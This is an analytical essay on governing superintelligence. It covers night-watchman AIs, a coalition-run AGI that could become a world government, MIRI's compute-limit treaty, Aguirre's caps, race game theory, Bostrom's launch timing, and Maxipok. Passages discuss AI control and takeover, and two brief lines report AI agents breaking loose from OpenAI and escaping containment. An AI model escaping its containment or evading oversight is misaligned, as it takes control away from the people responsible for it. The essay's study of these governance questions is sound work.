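When power is spread evenly, nobody can reliably stop every plague or every bid for world domination. A ruler strong enough to do that could also do almost anything else. Some researchers hope to avoid this dilemma with a superintelligence that is stronger than everyone but is limited to a few tasks. They call it a night watchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that protects people from violence and theft and does little more.

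Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a single enforcer with limited powers over the whole world. He imagines that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, that it will arrive within a year or two, and that engineers have basically solved alignment. He still expects this period to be dangerous, because a small group could release a plague if many people have powerful AI, and a country might start a nuclear war to avoid being dominated if only its rival has it.

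### What the watchman would prevent

Neyman's watchman would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would leave murders and ordinary disputes to national police and courts.

The watchman would also protect its own position by auditing or blocking any AI that might become powerful enough to challenge it. As the watchman kept improving itself, it could safely allow stronger AIs, so the limit on them wouldn't be permanent.

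The enforcer would also go well beyond keeping the peace by preventing extortion in negotiations, dictatorships that use AI to make themselves permanent, and premature claims to space. To illustrate the last, Neyman imagines that in 1700 England had given the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. We wouldn't consider that treaty binding today, because the people who signed it had no idea what they were trading and couldn't speak for later generations.

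One reader of Neyman's essay thought these extra duties would make the plan unacceptable to governments, since most hard bargaining uses leverage. This is a good objection, because the watchman would have to judge which threats are fair in order to prevent extortion. A rule against permanent dictatorship might also apply to China's government, whose consent the plan needs.

### Who would write its rules?

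Under this plan, the major powers would negotiate a written list of the watchman's duties. They would then train the watchman openly enough for each power to check that nobody had given it a secret loyalty. The treaty-enforcing AI in *AI 2027* has a similar origin.

Neyman compares the negotiation to the writing of the American Constitution. The states disagreed about the slave trade and about how many representatives each should have, but they compromised because they all wanted a union. This precedent is less reassuring than he suggests, because the delegates agreed that for twenty years Congress couldn't ban the import of slaves, and the people this harmed had no part in the decision. Neyman accepts that the negotiation might produce a similar compromise, such as an exception that lets China invade Taiwan.

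A panel of people, like a court, could settle unclear cases, or the watchman could predict what such a panel would decide. Changing the watchman's duties or retiring it would take a consensus of the major powers. The rules wouldn't name those powers, because the United States and China may not be important in a hundred years.

Neyman leaves most decisions about what comes next to people who will have much better advice from AI. They might form a world government, and the watchman would allow it as long as nobody forced anyone to join. But another reader noted that the result of a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails. Today countries can go to war as a last resort, and something has to replace that option if the watchman rules it out.

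Suppose two countries are negotiating over 100 star systems, and one has ships fast enough to reach 90 of them first. If each country keeps whatever it reaches when talks fail, the faster one won't accept fewer than 90. If nobody may leave the solar system until both countries agree, the slower one can hold out for half. So the people who write the watchman's rules would settle much of the question that Neyman wants to leave open.

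### How one project could become a world government

A supreme authority could also form without a treaty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note its author describes as work in progress, points out that the first project to build AGI has to decide whom the AGI will obey. The obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board could gain a decisive strategic advantage and become a de facto world government. Everyone else would then regain power only if the board chose to give it back.

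This is less likely if the project depends on outsiders, and it also matters who runs it:

| Who runs it | Who could stop it from ruling | Who would rule if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Its own government, which could seize the company | The chief executive or the largest shareholders |
| One government | Other countries, by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips | That government |
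| A coalition of governments | Fewer outsiders, since its members might make all the parts | The members, who could oppose one another |

Forethought argues that the possibility of a world government is a reason to prefer the coalition, though other considerations might outweigh it. A coalition is less likely to turn into a dictatorship because its members can resist one another. But it is also the hardest kind of project for outsiders to stop, so choosing it could make a world government more likely but less dangerous.

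The note favours a coalition of democracies over one that includes every country, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to sabotage the project.

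Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, because if votes followed population, a country could seize power by creating millions of digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very unfair. Suppose one country has 300 million people and 40% of the votes, and another has 75 million people and 10%. Their citizens start out with equal influence. If the second country's population grows to 7.5 billion while the first's stays the same, each of its citizens will have a hundredth as much influence as a citizen of the first.

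The arrangement would also be temporary. Forethought's model is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation whose members agreed in advance to renegotiate its rules after a few years. Unlike Intelsat, the coalition would have an invincible army, so something would have to make it keep its promise to renegotiate. An AI could serve as something like a night watchman over the coalition if its makers had designed it to put the deadline above any orders they gave later.

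In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that a plural society would produce a dominant institution. If that means one with uncontested military and economic power, none has ever existed. They see no clear reason why groups that disagree would accept permanent consolidation, since democracy is meant to prevent it and already gives them contracts, elections and laws for making deals. This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to agree to a watchman, though fear of nuclear war might change some minds. It is much weaker against Forethought's scenario, in which the leading project doesn't need anyone's agreement.

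### Why distance rules out central enforcement

Even an authority that ruled the whole Earth couldn't police distant stars from there. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea mentioned in a supplement to *AI 2040*. Every spacecraft sent to settle another star would carry an enforcer.

According to one of its footnotes, past empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. A message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long, and one to the Andromeda galaxy about ten million times as long. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. They would then have to decide who should punish the conqueror, and each would probably prefer to stay home and improve its own defences.

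Good defences might prevent wars between star systems, but Forethought thinks a single rogue settlement could still do three kinds of enormous harm. It could race to grab resources, burning up whole stars to make its probes slightly faster. It could create suffering on a scale far beyond factory farming. Or it could destroy everything within reach, perhaps by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter. Nobody knows whether physics allows this. One researcher Forethought cites puts the chance that someone could ever trigger it deliberately at about 25%.

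These are the acts the watchmen would forbid. Even a tiny risk per settlement makes them a serious problem. If 100 billion star systems each have a one-in-a-billion chance of going rogue, we should expect about 100 to do so. The watchmen would have to be far more reliable than that. To keep the expected number of failures to 0.01, each watchman's chance of ever failing would have to be one in ten trillion. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will make this possible.

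The watchmen could also make long-distance trade possible. Suppose Earl, on Earth, agrees to run computers full of blissful minds for Andy, in Andromeda, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his side of the bargain for more than two million years before he finds out. A watchman in Andromeda could check Andy's computers and make him keep his promise.

### How each watchman stays in charge

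A watchman would start with an advantage because it would arrive with the first probe, before anyone in the new settlement had built anything that could threaten it. It would monitor industrial growth and audit how people used computers. Any new superintelligence would have to share the watchman's goals or be unable to interfere with it. No probe could leave for another star without a copy of the watchman on board, so the system would spread as fast as the settlers did.

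This works only if no fast probe leaves before the watchmen. Suppose a rogue probe sets out at 90% of the speed of light, and a watchman follows a century later at 99%. The watchman catches up 1,000 years after its own departure, 990 light-years from home. By then the rogue could have settled many of the stars along the way. Forethought therefore wants to hold back every probe that could win such a race until the watchmen are ready. Slow probes that can't copy themselves could leave earlier.

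Settlers could vote to add new prohibitions, and the watchmen would receive the changes by radio or another signal. But because the universe is expanding, the most distant settlements will eventually be unable to receive messages from the centre. Their watchmen would have to keep enforcing the last rules they received.

### Rules fixed too early, and one flaw everywhere

Forethought admits that sending out the watchmen would be a form of lock-in. Their rules could prevent moral progress if they were too broad. People would find ways round them if they were too narrow, and rogues would change them if they were too easy to change. The proposal is therefore to delay settlement until people have thought carefully about the rules. One reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* thought that experience would teach people more than reflection. Under this reader's plan, people would increase their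 resources tenfold at a time within the solar system and see what went wrong before going further.

Even a short list of rules can have large effects. A rule to respect property, for example, would favor whoever owns it when enforcement begins. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that wealth from before AGI could turn into permanent ownership of galaxies. Because energy would limit how long a mind could run, someone with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The essay suggests forbidding people to sell their shares, or allocating only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leaving the rest for later.

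Goldstein and Salib are less worried about who owns what at the start, because trade redistributes property over time. Rockefeller's Standard Oil once had an enormous lead but doesn't dominate the world today, though they acknowledge that this is partly because the American government broke it up. A watchman that enforced property rights perfectly might prevent a future government from breaking up a dominant company, unless the watchman's rules allowed it.

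A flaw in the watchman's design could be worse than a flaw in its rules, because every settlement would share that design. Forethought considers using several designs, but the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, every settlement has the same 1% chance of losing its protection at once. With ten, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one design fails, but each protects only a tenth of the settlements. Using several designs is therefore a good defence against suffering, which stays where someone creates it, but a bad one against vacuum decay, because a single failure could destroy everyone.

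Even if everything worked, some people would also lose futures they want. For example, nobody could found a society free from all outside authority anywhere the watchmen had settled. Forethought suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. That would give later generations their independence, but it would leave nobody to stop them from creating suffering.

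### A few rules can require a lot of surveillance

Neyman hopes his watchman could keep surveillance minimal. Preparations for an invasion are easy to see, and he guesses that bioterrorism wouldn't be much harder to detect. But an enforcer has to watch more closely when the forbidden act can be small and hidden, so enforcing even a single rule can require a camera in every home.

Suppose one person in a million would release a plague if they could make one in a kitchen. In a world of eight billion people, that is 8,000 people. An enforcer that caught 99% of them would miss 80, and it would have to catch about 99.98% to miss fewer than two. To do that, it would have to monitor homes as well as laboratories and army bases.

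Forethought expects surveillance to be fairly extensive, and thinks it might have to cover every large industrial facility in every star system. It compares this with Bostrom's idea of "freedom tags", devices that everyone would wear so that a monitoring system could spot dangerous acts. Forethought hopes that watching large-scale industry would be enough, which is plausible if only huge machines can launch fast probes or damage the universe. Watching industry is less likely to prevent suffering, since someone could run many miserable minds on an ordinary-looking computer.

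AI could make such monitoring less intrusive than it would be with human inspectors. A reader of Neyman's essay pointed out that an AI inspector could search a house for biological weapons, report only what it found about them, and then have its memory erased. Another replied that people would have no reason to believe the searches were only for weapons, and that once searches were routine, governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the watchmen would enforce only their narrow rules.

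### One power above many

If such a guarantee is possible, a single central power could coexist with many independent ones. A million star systems could have a million constitutions, some democratic and some not, while one authority stopped them from destroying one another and left nearly everything else to them. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies, which would preserve some of the remedies that a world of separate states offers, such as emigration.

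The watchmen on distant probes would probably also count as a singleton, because they would all enforce one code even though no central computer would command them. If they kept running after their galaxies lost contact, they would become many singletons, since none could affect the others.

Goldstein and Salib describe a looser version, in which planets govern themselves within layers of federation, and the wider layers have weaker rules. The top layer has common rules but no unchallengeable ruler to enforce them. This would make bad rules easier to correct, but it might not stop a settlement determined to trigger vacuum decay.

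Members of a federation can resist a government that exceeds its authority, but nobody could resist a watchman that did the same. Its limits would therefore hold only as long as its goals included respecting them. If those goals were slightly wrong, none of the million constitutions below it would give anyone the power to correct them.

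## Superintelligence halted, or slow to change society

In most of the outcomes described so far, somebody builds a superintelligence and its effects spread quickly. But people might decide not to build one, or not for decades. Or AI might become extremely capable and still change society only as fast as hospitals, courts and companies can adapt. A choice between alignment and displacement leaves out both futures, because in the first there is no superintelligence to align, and in the second people stay in charge as the institutions they run slowly change.

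### MIRI's proposed treaty

MIRI's leaders expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, and its governance researchers have drafted a treaty to prevent that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the United States and China. Its main rules depend on how many arithmetic operations it takes to train a model:

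| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

These limits are low enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using the models they already have.

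To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored building. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by following supply chains and electricity use. A country that broke the rules would first face sanctions, and the coalition could then disrupt its AI projects by other means.

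The treaty would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues admit that this is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Eventually a home computer would be enough. They think a research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them.

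The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include a record of alignment research solving its problems over many years, and broad agreement that its methods work. A shorter pause might help a lot, but Scher and colleagues want a treaty that can last if alignment turns out to be hard.

MIRI concedes that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argues that the present course is worse, since perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence. That is a good answer for readers who think a company might succeed in aligning one, but it is odd coming from MIRI, which expects that nobody would control it.

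The proposal may also be getting harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can do much of the work of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control what people do with existing models as well as the training of new ones. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, which suggests that this point may not be far away.

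### Aguirre's higher limits

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would allow much more. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He wants companies to keep building systems that lack at least one of these, which he calls "Tool AI". For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a system that only answers questions may be general and intelligent but can't act by itself.

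Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit and more than any model had used when he wrote. He would also cap a system's running speed at 10^20 operations a second. That is as much computing as 100 to 10,000 human brains, by the estimates Restrepo uses, so the speed cap alone wouldn't keep AI at human level. Aguirre regards the caps as a barrier against superintelligence and relies on the law to discourage AGI.

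Under his plan, companies that build systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if nobody could prove they had been careless. In some cases executives could face criminal charges. A company could escape this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. Regulators would later add licences, and the most powerful systems would need safety guarantees before anyone developed them.

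Some enforcement could happen inside the chips. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. It could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within that time is no more than 150 kilometres from the sender.

Aguirre's plan is easier to accept than MIRI's because it places fewer demands on researchers and ordinary businesses, but it is also likely to fail sooner. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then two years after he proposed the cap, a model within it could match one that would originally have needed nine times as much computing. Aguirre recognises that the caps might have to be lowered or replaced by rules based on what a system can do.

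### Would rival states agree to stop?

The usual objection to both plans is that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, 2026) uses game theory to argue that even selfish states might agree to a moratorium.

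Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 point and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but raises its chance of losing control if it wins from zero to 15%.

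What the states do depends on *C*, the cost of losing control. Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". Their formulas give the following ranges for *C* when the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about how to build superintelligence:

| World | What the states do | Evenly matched states | Frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
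| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

*If both states make the same choice.

Suppose the states are evenly matched and *C* is 5, so that losing control is five times as far below defeat as victory is above it. If both pause, each expects 0.5 points. A state that breaks the pause expects only 0.08, because the risk of catastrophe cancels most of what it gains by moving faster. But if both race, each expects −0.33, and a state that pauses while the other races expects −0.43. So each state wants to do whatever it believes the other will do.

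If governments think losing control would be that bad, the main obstacle is a lack of trust, and inspections like MIRI's could provide that trust. Sharing the benefits would help too. If the loser still gets 0.3 points, evenly matched states can sustain a pause once *C* reaches about 0.8, half the value needed when the winner gets everything.

Roussel and colleagues assume the 15% risk based on surveys of AI researchers. With a 5% risk, *C* would have to reach 2.9 before evenly matched states could sustain a pause. The model may make pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that a pause removes all danger and that one of the states still gets a safe superintelligence. The model fits a delay on the way to superintelligence better than a ban that lasts for decades. It also treats each country as a single player who moves once, though a president facing an election may care more about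 next year's economy.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, the safety institutes that several governments have founded since, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Aguirre notes was later rescinded. The declaration and the institutes are fairly weak evidence about what those governments would give up.

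### What waiting would cost

A moratorium could also delay cures, a harm that the model leaves out. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that building one is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette. It considers only what would be best for people alive now.

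Its simplest calculation starts from an average of 40 remaining years of life. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Superintelligence could also be launched later, rather than now or never. If safety research lowers the risk each year, waiting may be better, although people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the current death rate (1/40 a year), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. At that point, another year of safety work would save about as much life as would be lost by waiting another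 year.

| Risk if launched today | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

In the second row, the slower rate leads to a launch with a risk of almost 19%. Many people would refuse that gamble even if it raised their life expectancy. Bostrom's later versions allow for this by valuing extra years less in a life that is already long, which lengthens the waits somewhat. Giving more weight to people who are old, sick or poor shortens the waits, because these people have less to lose and less time to wait.

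Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Once AGI exists, researchers can test the real system and use it to help with safety work, so the risk should fall quickly in the first few months. He therefore favours moving fast until AGI exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. MIRI wants to stop much earlier, because a dangerous system might escape or be stolen during testing. They disagree largely about whether anyone can safely study an AGI that might be misaligned.

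He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret military projects, or to countries that cooperate less. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps forward when the pause ends. A temporary ban might become permanent, or enforcing it might require a global police state. He prefers that the leader pause and use up part of its lead, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he acknowledges that the leaders are now only months apart.

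Some readers took the paper as a call to rush. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls it a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom says it doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and it leaves out future generations. That omission matters because, if there could be trillions of people after us, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction might justify a long delay, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

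### Is the choice between superintelligence and no progress?

One reader objected that the paper offers a false choice between building a superintelligence that can solve almost any problem and continuing to die at today's rate. The reader argued that people could use more limited AI to find treatments and make better decisions, and that each improvement would make them less likely to take a reckless gamble later. Aguirre makes a similar case for giving biologists and doctors powerful tools instead of replacing them.

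The objection lowers the 97% figure only modestly. If such tools raised average remaining life to 200 years, launching a superintelligence would still raise life expectancy at any risk below about 86%. The objection is a much stronger argument against a quick launch, because people with 200 years left lose much less by waiting. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait in the third row of the table rises from 9.4 years to about 24.

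Bostrom accepts this point in principle. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years if we became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%. But he doesn't estimate how likely that is, and he thinks new medicines would take a long time to reach most people. So the case for a quick launch depends heavily on how much medicine can achieve without superintelligence, a question the paper leaves largely unexamined.

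Aguirre is too relaxed about delay when he says almost everyone would still get the benefits. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait, or nearly 8% of the people now alive. Over 50 years, most people now alive would die. Some would have died before any cure reached them even without a delay, but a long moratorium would be a large sacrifice for people who are already old.

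### AI as normal technology

Bostrom and MIRI both assume that a superintelligence would transform the world soon after someone launched it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species that will either save or destroy us. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI through the same slow process as other inventions. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

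Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides that process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. A few people start using the products, and then everyone else gradually changes how they work. A test of the model is weak evidence of whether the products are useful, and much weaker evidence of how quickly an insurance company can reorganise itself around them.

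Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and six years to test it on patients. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, the whole process still takes just over six years. Making discovery a million times faster would save only another two weeks. Redesigning the trials to take half as long would save three years.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, gives more weight to how powerful AI might become. They call advanced AI transformative and want evidence about whether it will start to improve itself. But they still expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do. They chart opinions about AI on two axes: how seriously people take its potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. They accuse many AI chief executives of taking only the potential seriously,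 for example by predicting a century of progress within a few years.

They think institutions keep society stable but need serious reform, and that alignment is only one defence among many. They consider resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. A hospital that can keep treating patients after a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal or a misaligned AI.

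### How the argument has fared in 2026

AI's abilities have grown very quickly this year. Its refutations of a central conjecture about computing would have astonished most people in 2025. AI also does a growing share of AI research. Businesses have been much slower to adopt it. Neely (2026), a business adviser, writes in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* that limits on AI's abilities now rarely hold organisations back, and instead blames approval chains, procurement rules and professional habits, some of which exist for good reasons.

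Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts roughly this pattern of rapid progress in mathematics and slow adoption by companies. Mathematics has few of the obstacles they describe, because a computer can check a proof in minutes and nobody has to run a clinical trial, so rapid progress there doesn't refute them. Slow adoption doesn't prove them right either, because companies might be slow due to their rules or because AI still does worse at work that calls for judgment. If the second reason matters more, adoption could speed up suddenly when the models improve.

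AI companies are the most important exception to slow adoption. They can use a new model on the day they finish it, and their own staff decide how. If AI research speeds up inside a few laboratories, AI abilities could grow enormously before the rest of the economy has adapted to the previous model. Experiments and chip factories would still take time, but the companies wouldn't need agreement from patients or regulators.

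People and AIs with bad intentions can also ignore the obstacles. A bank may need two years to approve a new system, while a thief who uses AI to rob it needs no approval. The agents that broke loose inside OpenAI didn't wait for anyone to adopt them. Slow institutions are therefore a good reason to expect AI's benefits to arrive gradually, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of its dangers. This makes Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience more convincing than their general forecast, since slow adoption can leave defenders behind.

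*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the original essay, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't show whether the essay is wrong.

### Who benefits from talk of salvation and doom?

Other critics think the debate about superintelligence serves the companies that are building AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan argues that promises of salvation and warnings of extinction both make AI executives look like the only people who can guide humanity through the danger, and help them raise money and avoid ordinary regulation. The fear that a rival might build something worse can even make speeding up look like the responsible choice.

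James O'Sullivan says people neglect the harm AI already does. In Amazon's warehouses, software directs where workers walk and tracks their breaks. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at violent and abusive material to train AI to filter it out. He notes that Biden's AI order placed its strictest requirements on the largest models, and that Britain's AI taskforce focused on extreme risks that might never occur.

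Some of this is persuasive. Companies do gain when investors believe they are about to build the last invention humanity will need, and "AGI is coming anyway" is a convenient claim for those building it. But an argument can be useful to a company and still be true. Tobacco companies stood to gain if people believed smoking was safe, and makers of nicotine patches if people believed it was harmful, so researchers had to study smokers to find out which was true.

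The objection also fits some warnings much better than others. MIRI's treaty would stop the leading companies from training new frontier models, possibly for decades, and Aguirre would expose their executives to criminal charges, so it's hard to see either proposal as a way to raise money. MIRI and Aguirre also reject the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, which is O'Sullivan's main target. O'Sullivan suggests measures close to Aguirre's: developers might have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and treaties could limit the most dangerous research.

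O'Sullivan's argument is weaker when he treats superintelligence as a distant speculation whose predicted date always slips. That was a fair description of most predictions since the 1950s, but it is harder to defend now that AI agents can finish a week of skilled work. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that the political left has mostly chosen to mock or ignore AI and has left the debate about its future to the right. If so, people who worry about workers and corporate power have had less influence over the rules for AI than they could have had.

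It's possible to take both kinds of harm seriously. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, complains that stories about rogue machines and superviruses don't lead to realistic policies. Yet Butterick thinks an alignment failure could cause a catastrophe, and accepts that AI systems are already breaking out of the environments meant to contain them. A rule that made companies pay for the harm their systems cause would help a warehouse worker today and give those companies a reason not to build something they couldn't control.

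## Is the future either very good or nearly worthless?

People who expect superintelligence to bring either salvation or doom think a merely decent future is unlikely. If they were right, many hard choices would become simple. To choose between MIRI's treaty and a night watchman, for example, we would only need to ask which makes a catastrophe less likely, and could ignore most other differences between the worlds they would create.

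### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom calls this way of choosing Maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is any without an existential catastrophe. The rule is for people who want to do good impartially. He argues for it on the grounds that trillions of people could live after us, which might also justify a long delay to superintelligence.

Beckstead objected in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) that the argument shows how much the long-run future matters, but not that preventing catastrophes is the best way to improve it. People might also make smaller changes that last, which he calls trajectory changes. For example, early typewriter makers found the QWERTY keyboard convenient, and we still use it. The men who wrote the American Constitution could easily have written a different one, and it is now hard to amend. Preventing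 extinction would do far more good than making the future a millionth better, but it might also be far harder.

Bostrom replied in an email, which Beckstead published with the essay. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, than if many plausible futures lie in between. Extinction fits the two-category picture, and he mentioned the idea that many civilisations, if good enough to begin with, would approach the best possible course over time. But he allowed that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the value of the future might vary with them. He described when his rule works well but didn't claim to have shown that the world meets those conditions.

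### Dichotomy and the value formula

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, turns Bostrom's remark into a precise claim, called Dichotomy, and rejects it. Dichotomy says that, whatever we do, the difference our civilisation makes to the value of the universe is almost certain to be either near zero or very high. Even if futures fall into these two groups by default, Dichotomy would be false if we could make a future in between likely.

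To see how this supports Maxipok, let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we avoid it. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value of the future is P × K. Now compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which we waste the time or money. The change in expected value is PxKx − PbKb, which we can rewrite as:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

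The first part is the action's existential impact, which comes from making a catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from improving futures in which no catastrophe happens. If Dichotomy is true and differences within each group are tiny, the second part is always close to zero, so the best action overall must be very nearly the best at preventing catastrophes.

MacAskill and Assadi's main example is a world in which small terrorist groups can make a weapon that kills everyone. A strong world government would raise the chance of surviving this century from 99% to 100%. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the variety of cultures and moral views, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without this government is worth 1:

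| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | (1.00 − 0.99) × 1 | +0.01 |
| Trajectory impact | 1.00 × (0.95 − 1) | −0.05 |
| Total | | −0.04 |

Maxipok gives no weight to a 5% loss because a loss that small is not an existential catastrophe. The rule therefore recommends the government, even though the government makes things worse on balance.

The answer depends on how long the danger lasts. The government would be worth having if the total risk without it were above 5%. If terrorists had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, the chance of survival without the government would fall to about 94% after six centuries, so accepting the permanent 5% loss would be the better choice. The example therefore proves that following Maxipok can be a mistake, but not how often it is.

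### Would all good societies end up alike?

The first defence of Dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that good enough societies keep improving until they are close to the best possible. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that pass close enough while others fly away. Perhaps any society that achieves 1% of what is possible will eventually achieve 90%.

MacAskill and Assadi reply by imagining an immortal dictator who rules the world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. Or he might suspect that moral arguments would change his mind, and so make sure he never hears them. He would have no competitors to force him to improve. Even without a dictator, people might agree about what is good but be unable to act on it because of earlier decisions.

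Wealth is a better reason to expect improvement. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10 ln(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral causes, both in millions of dollars. Each extra dollar they spend on themselves adds less than the last, while each dollar for their causes adds the same amount. This person would spend all of a $1 million fortune on themselves, but only $10 million of a $1 trillion fortune, leaving 99.999% for moral causes. In a rich enough future, even people with a weak wish to do good might spend nearly all their wealth on it.

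But some selfish desires have no limit either. People might want to live as long as physics allows, or to collect as many galaxies as they can. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. And moral causes can be misguided, so a civilisation might spend trillions on temples to a god who doesn't exist.

A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, thought that moral disagreement might shrink. If people want to do whatever turns out to be right, and they share all their evidence, they should come to agree about which moral theories are likely to be right. This wouldn't work for people with fixed causes. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, no fact about farming will reconcile them. So the argument holds only if most powerful people care about morality in this open-ended way, and history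 gives little reason to expect that.

### Does value have an upper limit?

A second way to defend Dichotomy is to argue that very good futures are easy to reach because there is a limit to how good things can get. Imagine a hundred billion people who are all wonderfully happy and free, with no war and very little suffering, on an Earth whose wild places have recovered. Few of us would swap a guarantee of this for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. That suggests this future already has a large share of the value any future could have.

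We can express such a limit with a formula like *W*/(*W* + 25), where *W* is the number of very happy people in billions. A hundred billion people then achieve 80% of the greatest possible value, and a trillion achieve 98%, so almost any civilisation that survives and spreads will end up close to that maximum.

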